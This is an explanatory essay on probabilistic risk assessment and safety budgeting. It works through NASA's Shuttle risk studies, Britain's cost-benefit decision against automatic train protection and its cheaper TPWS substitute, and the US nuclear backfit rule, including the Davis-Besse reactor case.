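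For serious work, NASA relied on lists in which engineers recorded every way each part could fail and the worst thing that could follow. They rated a part Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the Shuttle, or Criticality 1R if such a part had a backup. NASA's policy was not to fly with these parts, so each one needed a waiver, supported by a written case for keeping it. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that these written cases served to justify the existing design, and that NASA put little emphasis on creative ways to remove the danger.

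After *Challenger*, NASA and its contractors reviewed the lists of critical items, and the number of items rose from 2,369 to 4,686. Such a list is little help to a manager who can afford to fix fifty of them, because the categories describe how bad a failure could be but not how likely it is. A single valve that fails once in a million flights is in a worse category than a pair of pumps that each fail once in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail on the same flight once in 10,000 flights. If a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, both will fail about once in 1,000 flights, which makes the pumps around a thousand times more dangerous than the valve.

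Contractors had done a few small PRAs before *Challenger*, but NASA told them to use its own experts' opinions as data. The experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without supporting analysis. The contractors' resulting estimate, that NASA would lose a Shuttle once in several thousand flights, therefore reflected the managers' existing confidence.

After the accident, NASA paid for two trial studies, one of the hydrazine-fuelled auxiliary power units and one of a system that kept the propellant tanks under pressure. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the analysts found that a few items accounted for most of the risk and that the lists had missed several important ways an accident could happen. Parts below the top category could account for as much as 30% of the risk. The analysts also showed that a spare power unit guarded against the failure of the others but added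 another place where hydrazine could leak and catch fire.

### The heat-shield tiles

The best-known of these studies was about the tiles that protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry. NASA approached Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, after the *Challenger* accident. She expected NASA to concentrate on the booster seals and wanted to "try to get the next one" (Ruvinsky, *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality*, 2003). She settled on the tiles after talking to astronauts and the head of mission safety, according to her account in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). She and her graduate student Paul Fischbeck delivered their report in December 1990.

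Technicians glued more than 20,000 tiles to each orbiter. By the time of the study described here, only two had come off in flight, one because of a weak bond and the other after debris hit it. Neither loss had damaged the aluminium skin, so there were no tile accidents from which to calculate the risk. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1994) instead divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for the tiles in each.

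1. Debonding. A tile comes off, because debris hits it or because the bond is poor.
2. Loss of adjacent tiles. The first gap may spread, leaving a larger bare patch.
3. Burn-through. Hot gas melts a hole in the skin, which is more likely if the patch is large.
4. Failure of a critical system. The heat destroys something under the skin that the orbiter needs to land.

In simplified form, these combine as follows:

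Risk from a zone = *N* × P(debonding) × Σ [P(patch of size *s*, given debonding) × P(burn-through, given *s*)] × P(critical failure, given burn-through)

*N* is the number of tiles in the zone, and the sum covers every possible patch size. Adding up the zones' risks gives the risk for the whole orbiter. The formula is a good approximation as long as debonding is rare.

Two invented zones of 400 tiles illustrate the calculation. The first zone is very hot but covers nothing vital. On a given flight, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a tile, a 20% chance that the loss leads to a burn-through, and a 5% chance that the burn-through is fatal, which multiply to a risk of 1 in 100,000. The second zone is cooler, but it lies in the path of falling foam and covers hydraulic lines. Its chance of losing a tile is 1 in 250. The gap stays small 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of burn-through, and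 spreads 10% of the time, with a 55% chance, so the average chance of burn-through is 10%. Half of all burn-throughs there would be fatal, so the risk is 0.004 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 5,000. An inspector who went by temperature would start with the first zone, although the second is twenty times as dangerous.

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck found a similar pattern on the real orbiter, where some of the most critical tiles were outside the hottest areas. About 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, so the average tile in that group contributed roughly 32 times as much risk as the average tile outside it. The most vulnerable areas were under the crew compartment and on the undersides of the wings near the fuselage, according to Carnegie Mellon Today's *Paul Fischbeck's Study Alerted NASA that Disaster Could Result*.

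They recommended that NASA inspect the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforce the insulation on the external tank and boosters where falling pieces could hit those tiles. They calculated that this would cut the risk of an accident caused by tile failure by about 70%. The tiles accounted for about 10% of the total risk of losing a Shuttle, so NASA could have removed about 7% of the total, mostly by directing maintenance better.

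Some of the danger came from the way people worked. Technicians could weaken a tile's bond by placing the tile off-centre or letting the glue dry before pressing the tile down. NASA had found one technician spitting into the glue to make it harden faster, which also weakened the bond. Workers tested bonds with a machine that pulled on the tiles, but this missed some loose tiles that experienced technicians could find by wiggling them. Marshall managed the external tank and its foam, while the Kennedy Space Center looked after the tiles. Nobody had connected the foam with the tile damage until a chemical analysis of the hole left by a missing tile pointed to debris from the tank.

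NASA followed part of the advice. Paté-Cornell told Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) that Kennedy ran special tests on the most critical zones, and that she had heard Marshall had strengthened the attachment of the foam. Managers at the Johnson Space Center decided that the report was no reason to change tile maintenance. Fischbeck said that NASA had taken much of the advice seriously and had tightened its limits on ice on the tank, but had never fully solved the problem. In the first 50 launches, he found that about 25 tiles per flight had damage at least an inch across.

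Twelve years before the *Columbia* accident, NASA had a numerical argument for the study's recommendation to keep foam attached to the tank. That work would have addressed the cause of the accident, even though the study was about tiles and the foam broke a carbon panel. Paté-Cornell said of the accident that the study "wasn't a prediction".

### A tool for choosing upgrades

In 1995 NASA paid for the first PRA to cover all phases of a Shuttle flight. In July 1996 its administrator, Daniel Goldin, ordered his safety office to build a tool for deciding which upgrades to fund. NASA's *Taking the Risk Out of Risk Assessment* (2005) quotes him complaining that the agency had spent billions of dollars on upgrades "without knowing how much they improve safety". The programme also stopped approving new design changes in 1996.

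Some of his staff thought a full PRA was too expensive and that NASA should spend the money strengthening the Shuttle instead. Paté-Cornell and Dillon reply by asking which part NASA should strengthen first, and by how much.

NASA and the University of Maryland developed a software tool called the Quantitative Risk Assessment System (QRAS). An analyst starts with a failure, such as a fuel leak, and draws a diagram of what could happen next. If the crew isolates the leak, the mission continues. If not, the mission may end early, or the fuel may ignite and destroy the vehicle. The analyst assigns a probability to each branch, and the software adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in disaster, for one part or for the whole Shuttle. To evaluate an upgrade, the analyst changes the probabilities it would affect and runs the calculation again. The difference between the two totals is the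 estimated reduction in risk from the upgrade.

The early version had serious gaps. In 2000, a panel that included Paté-Cornell reviewed NASA's work with it and found that teams at Johnson and Marshall had modelled their parts of the Shuttle under different ground rules, so NASA could not compare their results. The teams understated the risk by leaving out most parts below the top two categories, but overstated it by assuming that the failure of any part they included would cause an accident. Nobody could tell which error was larger. The teams also assumed that astronauts made no mistakes, except perhaps on landing. The software could not yet handle common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once.

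Dividing the model between two centres created the same problem as dividing the work. In 2001, two years before the *Columbia* accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon wrote that NASA needed an overarching model to capture links between systems, and gave foam from the external tank hitting the tiles as an example.

The National Research Council had reached a similar view in 1999. It thought QRAS could be very helpful, but advised NASA to be "very cautious" about using it to rank upgrades until QRAS had better models of human error, software, re-entry and hazards in orbit. NASA therefore had to make its upgrade decisions from 1999 to 2002 with an unfinished tool.

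### Dividing a fixed budget

Ranking upgrades by safety still leaves out the danger that projects run over budget, which NASA knew well. *Programmatic Risk Analysis for Critical Engineering Systems Under Tight Resource Constraints* (Dillon, Paté-Cornell and Guikema, 2003) presented APRAM, a model that divides a fixed budget between reducing technical risk, the chance that the hardware fails in use, and management risk, the chance that the project runs out of money or time. Stronger hardware reduces technical risk, but a manager who spends the whole budget on it has no reserve when the work costs more than expected. Paté-Cornell and Dillon began this work in a 1999 report on NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions, whose managers had little money to reduce either risk.

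An invented example shows how this kind of analysis can inform a safety budget. A spacecraft has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost on each flight and will fly 50 times. Engineers propose three upgrades. Upgrade A costs $300 million and lowers the risk per flight by 0.002, B costs $100 million and lowers it by 0.001, and C costs $500 million and lowers it by 0.0025. If *p* is the risk per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 50 flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

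| Choice | Cost ($m) | Risk per flight | Chance of a loss in 50 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 0 | 0.0100 | 39.5% |
| B | 100 | 0.0090 | 36.4% |
| A | 300 | 0.0080 | 33.1% |
| C | 500 | 0.0075 | 31.4% |
| A and B | 400 | 0.0070 | 29.6% |
| A and B, fitted after flight 20 | 400 | 0.0100, then 0.0070 | 33.8% |

C makes the largest single improvement, but A and B together reduce the risk more and cost $100 million less. With $400 million, the organisation should buy both. If its budget falls to $100 million, it can afford only B, and the chance of a loss rises from 29.6% to 36.4%. A manager who proposes that cut has to defend adding nearly seven percentage points of risk to save $300 million. A White House committee put the cost of recovering from *Challenger* at $12 billion, and at that figure the cut adds about $800 million of expected loss.

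Fitting A and B after flight 20 instead of at the start costs the same $400 million and leaves the spacecraft just as safe afterwards, but it raises the chance of a loss over the 50 flights by four percentage points. At the same valuation, that extra risk is equivalent to a cost of about $500 million. With six flights a year, postponing the spending would save about $43 million in interest at 3.5%.

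Management risk changes the plan again. Suppose there is a 40% chance that A will cost $400 million instead of $300 million. A manager who pays for B at once will be unable to finish A if it overruns, and the average chance of a loss is 32.3%. A manager who keeps the last $100 million in reserve until A is complete can finish A in either case, and buy B if the money is still there. This lowers the average to 31.0%, although any flights made while B is delayed would reduce the advantage.

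These sums are correct only if the upgrades prevent different accidents. If A and B both protect against the same engine failure, buying the second will add less benefit than the table shows. Analysts can find such an overlap with a full PRA, but not from a list that gives each proposal's benefit separately.

### How far the estimates could be trusted

The decisions in the example depend on the 1 in 100 figure, and NASA's estimates of the real figure changed a lot. Those estimates also covered different parts of the flight, so they are easy to misread.

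| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of losing a Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, around 1986 | Whole flight | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, around 1986 | Whole flight | About 1 in 100 |
| Study for the *Galileo* launch, 1989 | Ascent | 1 in 78 |
| First full PRA, 1995 | Ascent | 1 in 248 |
| First full PRA, 1995 | Whole flight, without most orbital debris | 1 in 131 |
| NASA's figure in 2002 | Launch | 1 in 556 |
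| NASA's model in 2006 | Whole flight | 1 in 67 |
| NASA's model in 2009 | Whole flight | 1 in 85 |
| Actual losses in the first 129 flights | Whole flight | 1 in 65 |

The 1995 figures are medians from the National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy*, which also gives 1 in 145 for the whole flight. In 2002 the NASA Office of Inspector General described the fall from 1 in 78 to 1 in 556 as an improvement in safety since *Challenger*. Some of the fall does reflect safer hardware, because NASA had redesigned the boosters and improved the engines. But part of it may reflect a change of method, since different analysts produced the two numbers.

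Hamlin, Canga and colleagues present the later models in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. The 2009 model puts the chance of losing the Shuttle during ascent at 1 in 288, about twice the 2002 figure for launch. The gap appears more than sixfold if the 2002 figure is compared with the later estimate for a whole flight. Even for ascent alone, the gap is wider than twofold if the risk includes damage that proves fatal later, as it did on *Columbia*. The 2006 model, which accounted for that accident but not the repairs and inspections that followed it, gave a 1 in 122 chance per flight that a fatal chain of events would begin during ascent.

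Debris accounts for much of the difference. In the 2006 model, debris striking the heat shield during ascent was the largest danger, at 1 in 250. It was more than twice as likely to destroy a Shuttle as everything in the 2002 launch figure combined. Leaving out a major cause does more harm than getting the total wrong, because it sends money to the wrong projects. If every risk were twice as high as NASA thought, all its upgrades would be worth twice as much, but their order of priority would stay the same.

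If Perrow is right about complex systems, a PRA will always miss some causes. The 1990 tile study by Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck partly answers this objection, because it included foam and so showed that the method could catch it. The lists of critical items missed causes too, and they offered no way to estimate how much the omissions mattered. PRAs are also easier to correct than impressions, although the main model included foam only after a fatal accident. After 2003 NASA reduced the loss of foam and gave crews ways to inspect the heat shield in orbit, repair it or wait for rescue. Hamlin and colleagues calculated that these steps cut the risk from ascent debris by about 70%, to 1 in 840. The greatest danger was then tiny meteoroids and orbital debris, which made up 31% of the total risk and which the 1995 study had mostly ignored.

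### Too few flights

NASA had flown only 24 Shuttle missions before *Challenger*, and it never had enough flights to measure the risk directly. Hamlin and colleagues say that their estimate of 1 in 85 agrees closely with the record of two losses in 129 flights. But two losses are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A 90% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 360, and NASA kept changing the Shuttle during those flights. The model's range, from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123, is much narrower because the model draws on tests and the records of individual parts.

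Combining such evidence requires Bayesian methods, which start from an initial degree of belief and revise it as results come in. Many people at NASA thought this too subjective. Paté-Cornell and Dillon answer that NASA had no better alternative, because a new spacecraft has no long record. Feynman's two estimates show how much a single result can change a belief. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of an accident within the first 25 flights was 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it was about 22%. Someone who was 99% sure of the managers' figure before *Challenger*, and 1% sure of the engineers', should have been about 90% sure of the engineers' figure afterwards.

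Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a 1990 analysis by Stan Kaplan, who showed that applying Bayesian methods to the Shuttle's near-misses could have revealed a much higher risk before the *Challenger* accident. Analysts can only do this if the evidence reaches them. Before the first Shuttle flew, engineers fired foam at tiles and found that it cracked their coating at 740 feet per second, close to the speed of the piece that hit *Columbia*. They reported this in 1979, but Fischbeck told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that he had not known about it when he finished his own study in 1990.

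*Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the appendix on method in the National Research Council's 1988 review, recommends showing each estimate as a curve that is wider when there is less evidence. Managers can then see whether they need a new design or only more tests. A single figure such as 1 in 556 doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, so readers can mistake a guess for a measurement.

### Numbers that nobody has to act on

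A PRA does not require anyone to spend money. The appendix limits PRA to estimating risk and leaves managers to weigh that risk against cost and performance. Hamlin and colleagues likewise list budgets among the other factors in Shuttle decisions. Johnson could therefore read the tile study and change nothing without breaking any rule.

NASA had to commission a PRA to get approval to launch the *Galileo* space probe, because the probe carried plutonium and not because of the risk to the crew. The analysts concluded that the Shuttle had about a 1 in 78 chance of failing during ascent, but that the plutonium posed little danger to the public. That was enough for the launch to go ahead.

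Organisations can also adjust a calculation until it gives an acceptable answer. In 2005, as NASA prepared for its first flight since the *Columbia* accident, the *New York Times* reported from leaked documents that the agency had changed its statistical methods for judging debris risk because the Shuttle could not meet the usual standard. *NASA Disputes Claims of Lowered Risk Standards for Shuttle* (Malik, 2005) reports that Wayne Hale, the deputy programme manager, denied this and said NASA was "sharpening the pencil", not hiding any risk. That can be a fair description, since better data may justify a lower estimate. But engineers had been worried enough to send the documents to a newspaper instead of raising the matter with him.

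In June, senior managers ruled that the chance of debris hitting *Discovery* had fallen to "acceptable levels", according to Schwartz, Revkin and Wald (2005). *Discovery* took off the next month, and a large piece of foam broke away from its tank and missed the orbiter. The written standard did not stop the launch, but it allowed NASA's engineers, and then reporters, to compare the new calculations with the old ones and ask why they had changed, which nobody could have done with the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

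## Automatic train protection on Britain's railways

The British government acted on a risk analysis, whereas NASA's managers could read one and leave their plans unchanged. In 1989 the government promised to pay for automatic train protection, a system that would stop trains from passing red signals. It withdrew the promise in 1995 because the system would cost about £14 million for each death prevented. Two collisions in the next five years killed 38 people and reopened the argument over whether to pay for it.

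### A promise without a price

On 12 December 1988 a commuter train ran into the back of the 07:18 from Basingstoke near Clapham Junction, in south London, and 35 people died. The government asked a barrister, Anthony Hidden, to investigate. He traced the accident to a resignalling job two weeks earlier. Technicians had left an old wire in place, and nobody had checked the work. When later work disturbed the wire, it carried a false message to a signal.

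*Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) made 93 recommendations, including that British Rail, the state-owned company that then ran the railway, should fit automatic train protection (ATP) within five years of choosing a design. ATP applies the brakes when a train is about to pass a red signal. It would not have prevented the Clapham accident, because the signal was wrong. But in March 1989, during the inquiry, drivers passed red signals at Purley and Bellgrove, and people died in both collisions. Hidden made his wider recommendations with all three accidents in mind.

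Cecil Parkinson, the transport secretary, presented the findings to the House of Commons that November. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, quotes his assurance that "finance will not stand in the way" of carrying them out. A month before Clapham, British Rail had decided to introduce ATP, though over ten years. John Prescott, speaking for the opposition, asked what ATP and the other new equipment would cost. Parkinson gave no figure and said British Rail would have to develop the technology because nobody sold it ready-made. In February 1990 British Rail accepted every recommendation that applied to it, according to Hansard (1990).

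The two men also disagreed about whether a shortage of money had contributed to the accident. Prescott said that government grants to British Rail had fallen by 51% in five years, and that a third of the staff on the resignalling work had gone 13 weeks without a day off. Parkinson replied that British Rail's revenue had grown faster than its grant had shrunk, and that the company had told the inquiry that lack of funds had never limited its spending on safety. Hidden had no doubt that British Rail's chairman was sincere in giving safety the highest priority, but the company's technicians were still exhausted.

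### How the system works

Most main-line trains already had a simpler warning system. A horn sounded in the cab as the train approached a yellow or red signal, and the brakes came on unless the driver pressed a button. Once the driver had pressed it, nothing else would stop the train from passing a red signal.

With ATP, equipment on the track sends a computer on the train the distance to the next red signal and the speed limits that apply. The computer continuously calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. If the brakes can slow a train by *a* metres per second every second, the highest safe speed at a distance *d* from the signal is √(2*ad*). If *a* is 0.7, this speed is about 84 mph at one kilometre, 59 mph at 500 metres and 26 mph at 100 metres. Real systems add a safety margin. If the driver doesn't notice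 the signal, the computer starts braking long before the train reaches it.

British Rail tested two versions of automatic train protection (ATP), one on the Great Western main line and one on the Chiltern line, and by 1994 had found that both worked. But Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, gives two reasons why ATP was poor value. It was expensive, especially when added to existing signalling, because both tracks and trains needed a lot of extra equipment. And drivers were already very good at obeying signals, so there were few accidents for it to prevent.

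### Fourteen million pounds per death

In a cost-benefit study completed in 1994, British Rail estimated the net cash cost of fitting and running ATP across the network at about £759 million over 20 years, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1996). StrategicRISK, a trade magazine, reports that this was far more than Hidden had expected. It estimates that ATP would have saved roughly 50 lives, at about £14 million each. The usual benchmark for road schemes was about £700,000 per life saved. British Rail was prepared to spend about £2 million, but the estimate for ATP was seven times that.

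Andrew Evans, a transport statistician, gives the figures behind the £14 million. After discounting future sums at 8% a year, he puts the cost of ATP at £482 million. Subtracting the £32 million of damage and disruption it would avoid leaves £450 million to justify by the casualties prevented. Evans values the prevented casualties at £25 million, using £784,000 per death, so they amount to about 32 deaths after discounting, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. Dividing £450 million by 32 gives about £14 million.

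ATP's cost was high enough to meet even the legal test of gross disproportion. The value placed on preventing casualties would have had to be multiplied by 18 to equal the cost, well above the factor of ten in HSE's chemical plant example.

The result doesn't depend much on the discount rate either. Evans says 8% is higher than analysts would now use. At 3.5%, 20 equal yearly benefits would be worth about 45% more, which would raise the ratio of benefits to costs from 0.12 to 0.17 at most. He also thinks, with hindsight, that British Rail's cost estimate was too low, and a higher estimate would bring the ratio back down.

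Brian Mawhinney, the transport secretary, announced in a written answer on 30 March 1995 that he would not require ATP across the network. He said the accidents it could prevent caused about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, had advised him that other investments would probably save more lives and give better value, and he accepted its advice in full.

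Mawhinney kept both pilots running and said that new high-speed lines should have ATP as standard. He also listed cheaper projects. One was a device to remind a driver waiting at a red signal not to start, which could provide up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. Another would upgrade the existing warning system so that it braked a train approaching a red signal too fast. British Rail and Railtrack, the company that had taken over the track in preparation for privatisation, were still drawing up the specification for this upgrade.

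### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

On 19 September 1997 an express from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The express had ATP on board as part of the Great Western pilot, but the driver was not using it, and the older warning system was out of order. These passengers needed a rule against running an express at full speed with neither system in use. Fitting ATP to the rest of the network would not have helped them.

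On 5 October 1999, a local train without automatic train protection left Paddington station, passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided almost head-on with an incoming express. The crash and the fire that followed killed 31 people.

The Independent complained that officials had promised ATP after Clapham and never delivered it, and that later accident reports had repeatedly referred to Hidden's advice. Evans, by contrast, told the BBC (1999) that rejecting ATP had been correct even given the new crash, and that nobody had made the decision "coldly or heartlessly".

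The two accidents killed 38 people within five years of Mawhinney's decision, whereas British Rail had expected ATP to save about 50 lives in 20 years. This may mean the estimate was too low, but a few severe accidents account for many of the deaths in this kind of record, so any short period can look much better or worse than the average. Evans and Verlander (1996), in *Estimating the consequences of accidents*, had to rely on historical accidents for the same purpose. Even if ATP would have saved twice as many lives as British Rail expected, each life saved would still have cost about £7 million, more than three times the railway's benchmark.

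### The cheaper device

The improved warning system became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which checks trains only at certain points. A pair of radio loops between the rails, some way before a signal, triggers the brakes if a train approaches a red light too fast. Another pair at the signal triggers them if a train passes it at red. The driver can speed up again after the first check, and a very fast train may run well past the signal before it stops. TPWS therefore offers less protection than ATP, but engineers can limit it to the signals where a mistake would be most dangerous.

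In August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, ministers made regulations requiring train operators and Railtrack to fit ATP where reasonably practicable and TPWS otherwise, by the end of 2003. After the crash Prescott, by then deputy prime minister, asked Sir David Davies, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, to recommend a national strategy. Railway Gazette reported that Davies supported fitting TPWS at 12,000 critical signals and speed restrictions. The industry completed the work in 2002 and 2003.

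The table compares ATP and TPWS with Positive Train Control (PTC), the American version of ATP. All but the last row come from Evans, who took the American figures from the Federal Railroad Administration. The last row is the cost minus avoided damage, divided by the number of deaths prevented, with injuries converted into equivalent deaths.

| | ATP | TPWS | PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 8% | None | 3% |
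| Value per death prevented | £0.784m | £1.25m | $6.0m |
| Cost over 20 years | £482m | £550m | $13,205m |
| Casualties prevented | £25m | £59m | $473m |
| Damage and disruption avoided | £32m | £40m | $201m |
| Benefits divided by costs | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Net cost per death prevented | About £14m | About £11m | About $165m |

TPWS also fails the test that ruled out ATP. At about £11 million per death prevented, it cost nearly nine times the official value. Evans says that Parliament avoided the question of whether TPWS was reasonably practicable by making it compulsory. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a history by Britain's rail regulator, describes the cost of TPWS as a fraction of that of full ATP. If British Rail's 1994 estimate of £759 million for ATP was right, the £550 million cost of TPWS was about 60% of that, allowing for inflation.

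The industry estimated that TPWS would remove over 80% of the risk that ATP could prevent, according to Hansard (2002). A later industry document on the Railway Gazette website gives a lower figure, a 60% reduction in the risk from trains passing red signals, speeding and hitting buffers, with TPWS on about 40% of the network. On either estimate, most of the gain came from equipping the more dangerous places.

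Evans found that Britain had no fatal accident of the kind ATP prevents between the completion of TPWS and early 2012. At least five had occurred between 1989 and 1999, at Purley, Bellgrove, Cowden (a collision in 1994), Southall and Ladbroke Grove. If such accidents had continued at that rate, the chance of none in eight years would have been about 3%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but TPWS may not be the only cause, because fatal train collisions and derailments per kilometre travelled had already been falling by about 5.5% a year since 1967, enough to halve the risk in under 13 years.

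### The joint inquiry

Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated Ladbroke Grove, and Professor John Uff, who investigated Southall, held a joint inquiry into train protection. Their report, published on 29 March 2001, supported finishing the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) by the end of 2003, but only as a temporary measure. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reported that they wanted regulations requiring full automatic train protection (ATP) by 2008 on every route where trains exceeded 160 km/h (about 100 mph). The new equipment would follow a common European standard, the European Train Control System (ETCS). Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* says Cullen and Uff found little evidence of long-term planning in the decisions of the previous 20 years.

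An industry team replied in April 2002 that the accelerated timetable would cost £75 million per life saved. Most of the increase from £14 million could be due to TPWS. If TPWS removes 80% of the risk, a full system prevents only a fifth as many deaths as it would have without TPWS, so at the 1994 cost, each death prevented would cost about £70 million.

The team also argued that the timetable would increase deaths overall, because passengers would move to the more dangerous roads. HSE's *Train Protection*, a review of the team's economic work, agreed that the timetable was inappropriate but found many weaknesses in the analysis, including serious errors in both directions. Evans and a colleague later examined a related argument, that raising fares to pay for a system like ATP would drive passengers into cars, and found that the effect on total safety would be small. The industry team also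 worried about lost capacity on busy lines, a concern that Evans's study of fares doesn't resolve.

Britain did not meet the 2008 date. ORR later accepted that TPWS had reduced the risk so much that fitting ETCS purely for protection was not reasonably practicable. In 2009, 4.2% of British track had ATP, compared with 47.2% in France and 90% in Germany. According to the regulator's history, TPWS was meant to serve for ten years at most, but it remains the most common system on the network. On the Chiltern line, where British Rail ran one of its pilots, the ATP equipment has become less reliable and trains depend increasingly on TPWS, according to Sotera Risk Solutions' *Risk assessment of the Chiltern train protection strategy*.

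A postponed upgrade normally stays just as useful until somebody pays for it, but TPWS, the cheap substitute for ATP, removed most of the reason for buying the expensive system. That is a good outcome if the remaining risk is small. Engineers now have to justify ATP mainly by other benefits, such as running more trains, and Evans says analysts have struggled to measure those benefits.

### Where else the money could go

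Many people in the railway industry believe that a railway should fit any device that can eliminate a known risk. Evans thinks this principle created much of the pressure for ATP. He objects that it ignores the size of the risk and the cost of removing it. If other schemes could prevent a death for £2 million, spending £759 million on them would prevent about 380 deaths, compared with about 50 if the money went to ATP. Passengers on an unprotected train could reasonably object to being among the 50, but the 380 would have an equally good complaint if the railway chose ATP. They are harder to think about because nobody can say which accidents would kill them.

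*The Toss of a Coin*, a memoir on ABCtales, describes a ranking of railway safety schemes by cost per life saved, based on comparisons its narrator helped to make. It places automatic train protection (ATP) in the third quarter of the list. Some recommendations from the inquiry into a fatal fire at King's Cross underground station cost over £100 million per life saved, while a ban on smoking in enclosed stations halved the fire risk that the narrator's team had identified. A manager who funded every inquiry's recommendations in the order they were published would have spent a great deal on fire precautions after the smoking ban had removed much of the danger.

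Evans would go further and drop the legal requirement for gross disproportion. He points out that there was no official value for preventing a death when the Court of Appeal set that test in 1949. The widow in the case received £984 in compensation, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. The official value in 2009 was £1.59 million, roughly 60 times as much, so he sees no need to add a margin for safety. The rail regulator replies that Parliament could have changed the old wording when it passed the current law in 1974, but kept it. The regulator is probably right about the law, but Evans has a good argument for changing it.

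The argument for spending the money elsewhere depends on evidence that somebody did so. In 1995 Mawhinney named several projects but gave no sum for any of them. Nobody had set aside the £759 million, so rejecting ATP did not free that money for better schemes. Level crossings were an obvious candidate for spending, since they accounted for 39% of deaths on British railways between 2000 and 2009, excluding trespassers and suicides, while train collisions and derailments accounted for 8%. Yet Evans found no fall in fatal level-crossing accidents between 1980 and 2009. Britain's crossings were already safe by European standards, so further improvement may have been hard to achieve. Still, the public could not check whether the decision had saved lives as well as money.

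### Large accidents and public reaction

Surveys give little support to another criticism of the £14 million figure, that British Rail should have counted 31 deaths in one collision as worse than 31 deaths in separate accidents. Evans describes three major British studies of how people value rail and road safety, and all three found no reason to place a higher value on preventing deaths in large accidents. The second found that people valued preventing a railway death about as much as preventing a road death, even after the Ladbroke Grove crash.

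Parliament, by contrast, made the Train Protection and Warning System compulsory at a cost of about £11 million per death prevented. The US Congress went much further in 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth in California killed 25 people. It ordered railways to install positive train control (PTC), although the safety benefits were worth a twentieth of the cost. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that Congress had "in effect set its own value on PTC".

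These votes may show that the surveys miss something real, such as anger at an operator that knew how to prevent a crash and chose not to. They may equally show that politicians respond to deaths that make the news. Either way, the reaction matters to an organisation setting a budget, because a railway that rejects a device as too expensive may have to buy it in a hurry after an accident, pay for inquiries and repair its reputation. British Rail could have included that possibility in its calculation, which would have strengthened the case for ATP somewhat, but nobody has shown that it would have closed a gap of seven times the benchmark.

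A more serious criticism is that the industry took more than eight years after Mawhinney's statement to finish fitting TPWS. Such a device might have stopped the local train at Ladbroke Grove, but the government did not make it compulsory until two months before the crash. Ministers had good reasons to refuse ATP in 1995, but those reasons did not justify leaving its replacement without a budget or a completion date.

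The 1989 promise had a similar fault. Parkinson committed the government to a system that British Rail had not yet developed, at a cost he could not state, so the later refusal looked like a betrayal even to people who might have accepted the cost-benefit calculation. He could have promised to pay for the pilot schemes, and then for the whole network if the cost per death prevented was below a published limit. British Rail would then have reported in 1994 that ATP had missed the limit, and people could have discussed what the railway should fit instead.

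## Cost rules in US nuclear regulation and the Davis-Besse reactor

In 1989 the British government promised to pay for train protection without knowing the price. American law similarly requires some nuclear reactor safety work regardless of cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, must order any upgrade that is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. It can normally order an upgrade beyond that level only if the safety gain is substantial and justifies the expense.

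In 2001, NRC staff suspected that Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, no longer met the minimum safety standard. They drafted an order to shut it down but then let it run for another seven weeks, partly because of a risk estimate. After it shut down, workers found that acid had eaten through six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel.

### The backfit rule

"Backfitting" is the NRC's word for changing an existing plant, or the way its owner runs it, because of a new requirement or a new interpretation of an old one. GAO reviewed the practice in the 1980s and found disagreement over what counted as a backfit. It concluded that utilities should have to comply with a new demand only if a designated NRC official had imposed it after a written analysis showed that it would substantially increase protection. The NRC adopted a similar rule in 1985.

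The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit group, challenged the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It argued that the Atomic Energy Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost when deciding whether to order a backfit. The federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down. Judge Mikva later explained in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989) that the 1985 rule had violated the Act by letting the NRC consider costs in setting the standard of adequate protection. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to remove the ambiguity, and the court upheld the new version the following year, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), a law reporter's summary. The NRC could therefore still consider cost when deciding whether to order backfits that went beyond adequate protection.

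The current text, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, section 50.109 of the federal nuclear regulations, exempts three kinds of backfit from the cost test:

1. The plant needs the change to comply with its licence or the NRC's existing rules.
2. The change is necessary for adequate protection.
3. The NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection counts as adequate.

If there are several ways to meet the minimum safety standard, the owner can usually choose the cheapest. For any backfit not needed to meet that standard, the NRC must write an analysis of the costs and benefits. The costs include the electricity the plant does not produce while it is shut. The analysis may also cover the radiation exposure of the workers who install the equipment and the safety risk of making the plant more complicated.

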